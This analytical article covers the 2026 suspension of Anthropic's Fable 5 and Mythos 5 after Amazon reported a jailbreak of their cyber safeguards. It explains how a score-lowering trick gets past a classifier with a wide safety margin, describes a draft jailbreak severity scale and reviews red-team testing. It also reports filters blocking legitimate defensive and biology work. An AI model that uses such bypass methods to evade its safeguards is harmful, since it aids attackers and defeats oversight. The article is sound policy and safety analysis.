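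On June 26 the government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the negotiations had made "significant progress" and that the company had committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organizations, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

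The government has said little in public about its reasons. It cited national security authorities, and an official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Tom's Hardware reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended. The public knows of the center's favorable opinion of them only through Anthropic. There appears to be no official account of what the government thought an attacker could do with the bypass.

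### Anthropic's defense

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. The exploit is the more worrying part of Amazon's report. Anthropic's June 12 statement described only minor, previously known vulnerabilities and did not mention the exploit, but Anthropic did mention it on June 30.

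For the rest of the defense, Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, a zone it calls the *safety margin*. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and truly harmful ones score at least 60. If it blocks everything above 40, a trick that lowers a request's score by 15 points still fails for harmful requests, since a 60 becomes a 45. The same trick works for a fairly innocent request that would normally score 50, because its score falls to 35.

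Anthropic calls the second case a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak, which gets one specific kind of dangerous help, is more serious, and a universal one is worse still. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 as minor. It had made Fable 5's margin much wider than in any earlier launch, so minor jailbreaks were to be expected.

On these facts, the Amazon report shows that Fable 5's safeguards don't block every request in the zone they cover. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that attackers can't use the model to become far more dangerous. Suppose people would find a minor bypass soon after launch in 90% of cases if the safeguards were strong and in 99% of cases if they were weak. If someone thought strong and weak safeguards were equally likely, learning of such a bypass should raise their probability of weak safeguards from 50% to only about 52%.

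But Anthropic's comparison with weaker models covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, which may have been easy to find. The same technique might let Fable 5 find flaws in harder code that no other public model could find. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but this describes only what the researchers demonstrated.

A direct test would apply the method to vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. If the method failed in all 30 independent attempts, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its success rate at about 10%. No such test appears to be public. Without one, the government had some reason to restrict a model released three days earlier while specialists examined the bypass.

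Export controls were a poor way to do this. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American attackers would have kept access. The directive also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had fewer restrictions and so had much less need for a jailbreak. This suggests officials may have been worried about the model's abilities as much as about the weakness in its safeguards.

Anthropic also objected that if a narrow potential jailbreak justified a recall, nearly all releases of frontier models would stop. This is probably true, since the UK AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. It is a strong argument that the standard would have serious drawbacks. But someone who thinks such models are too dangerous to release with imperfect safeguards would accept them, so how much risk is acceptable remains an open question.

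### Who decides

Before the suspension, Anthropic had judged whether its evidence justified release and whether reported jailbreaks mattered. The government overruled it within three days of launch, without publishing a standard that the company had failed to meet. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a statute to set out a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

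ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* attributes the end of the export controls to tighter safeguards and an offer to give the government more early access. Anthropic promised to let government partners test its most advanced models and their safeguards before broad release, alongside its own technical staff. It also promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the repaired safeguards for independent testing, and provide computing power for joint research.

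These commitments give officials better evidence sooner. A government tester who had already measured how much Fable 5 reveals under a minor bypass could have checked Anthropic's argument in June much faster. But the commitments don't specify how serious a jailbreak must be before the government may intervene, or who decides if the government's experts and the company disagree.

The technical fix was a new classifier that blocks the method in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. Because an attacker can try many times, this rate is reassuring only if the system detects repeated attempts or the answers that get through are of little use. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

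### A draft scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In early July it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
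| Capability gain | The answers add nothing to the tools attackers already have | The answers match an expert's work or greatly speed up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses them |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works from one prompt, on the first or second try |
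| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The capability score runs up to 4. If it is zero, Anthropic rates the finding as informational, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise, assessors add the four scores and convert the total into a band. The bands are CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times as serious as the one below.

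Assessors may raise the result but not lower it. They might raise it if no repair is possible in the near term, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when an attacker combines it with other unsolved problems. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behavior for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, gets CJS-0 because tutorials already explain it.

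The rule about zero gain makes sense because a jailbreak that reveals only textbook information is embarrassing but not dangerous, even if millions of people can use it. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, weaker models could match every result, so the capability score would be zero and the rating CJS-0. The rule, which Anthropic drafted, would therefore have decided the June dispute in Anthropic's favor.

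Assessors could still disagree about what to score. They would reach Anthropic's answer if they scored only the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers found, but they would need the missing test to score what the technique could extract from Fable 5 on harder code. A final version of the scale should specify which to score, because the choice can matter more than the other three scores combined.

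Adding the scores has another drawback. A secret jailbreak that gives experts important new abilities may get the same total as a weaker one that anybody can find online. Equal totals make sense for deciding what to fix today, since more people will use the public jailbreak. They are less suitable for assessing the threat from a well-funded group, which could hire the specialist who knows the secret one. Assessors would then have to use their discretion to raise the secret jailbreak's rating.

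Resilient Cyber compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Security teams learned that a severe flaw on an unreachable machine can matter less than a moderate one that criminals are already exploiting. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS scores. Similarly, a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less serious than an identical jailbreak of a model that controls a company's live systems. None of the four axes accounts for what the model can reach.

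Anthropic partly allows for this in its response plan. It says it will begin preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that someone is using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and has opened a HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It has not set repair deadlines for less severe jailbreaks.

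Resilient Cyber also doubts that companies should own a scale that rates their own models. It suggests an independent body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The commentator discloses being a founding member of that project, but the objection is still sound, because a developer that controls both the safeguards and the definition of "critical" can improve its record by changing either.

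In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still called the scale an early draft. If the September finding of no "critical-severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1 refers to the draft's bands, it does not limit how many jailbreaks there could be in the high band.

### The cost of false alarms

A developer can nearly always make a classifier harder to beat by making it block more, but this also tends to cause more false alarms. False alarms are therefore part of the trade-off for a good red-team result, and Anthropic accepted many of them with Fable 5.

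| 2026 | Change | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 launches with a wide safety margin and almost all biology blocked | Fable 5 hands over to an older model in under 5% of sessions |
| July | New cyber classifier after the Amazon report | More blocks during routine coding and debugging; Anthropic gave no figure |
| August | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer handovers on biology in Anthropic's tests |
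| September | Fable 5.1 launches with revised cyber safeguards | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |

As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, the June figure includes correct blocks, so it is only an upper limit on the disruption, not a rate of false alarms. It is also an average over all users, so a biologist might see a block in nearly every session while an accountant might never see one.

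Anthropic's definition of a false positive also leaves out some of the legitimate work that the classifier blocks. The system card for Fable 5.1 describes false positives as uses the classifier is not intended to block. Anthropic intends to block even authorized penetration testing (attacks that a company commissions on its own systems), so those refusals count as correct.

Mowshowitz defends the strict launch in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that Anthropic would never have offered the public an unfiltered Mythos, so the practical choice was between losing Fable 5 for 5% of requests and using the older Opus for all of them. This argument is convincing for an ordinary customer in June. Anthropic makes a similar argument about biology, saying that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

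This defense is weaker in cybersecurity, where false alarms can increase risk. If a filter stops defenders from finding a flaw and criminals find it with another tool, the filter has helped the criminals. In a small example, the classifier sent the commentator at Resilient Cyber back to Opus 4.8 when he used Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks. A safety argument should weigh delays to defensive work against the attacks that the filter prevents.

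Anthropic moved in this direction in September, when it began letting the public use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. The newer model therefore allows much of what the Amazon researchers had to bypass safeguards to do in June. This fits Anthropic's claim that the behavior was never very dangerous, but it isn't independent support for the claim, because Anthropic made both judgments. Producing the exploit code in Amazon's report would still count as a breach. Fable 5.1 also passes requests for penetration testing and for scanning compiled programs to an Opus model, and its safeguards still trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5.

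Anthropic is setting up two programs, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, that give vetted users access to Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions. They are for people whose work the filters affect most. After the August update, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology. Vetting can help these users without loosening the public filter, but it also creates more accounts worth stealing.

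Loosening a filter also weakens the old red-team evidence. Before launching Fable 5.1, Anthropic had two outside organizations test its cyber safeguards and had Gray Swan run automated attacks on them. For the August biology update, it published a reduction in handovers but no matching figure for attacks. Suppose two of 100 handovers involve people who want a weapon, and an update removes 85 of the 100. Readers can't tell from the total whether those two are among the 15 that remain. They could judge each update much better if Anthropic published both the share of harmless requests the new classifier blocks and the share of a fixed set of attacks it stops.
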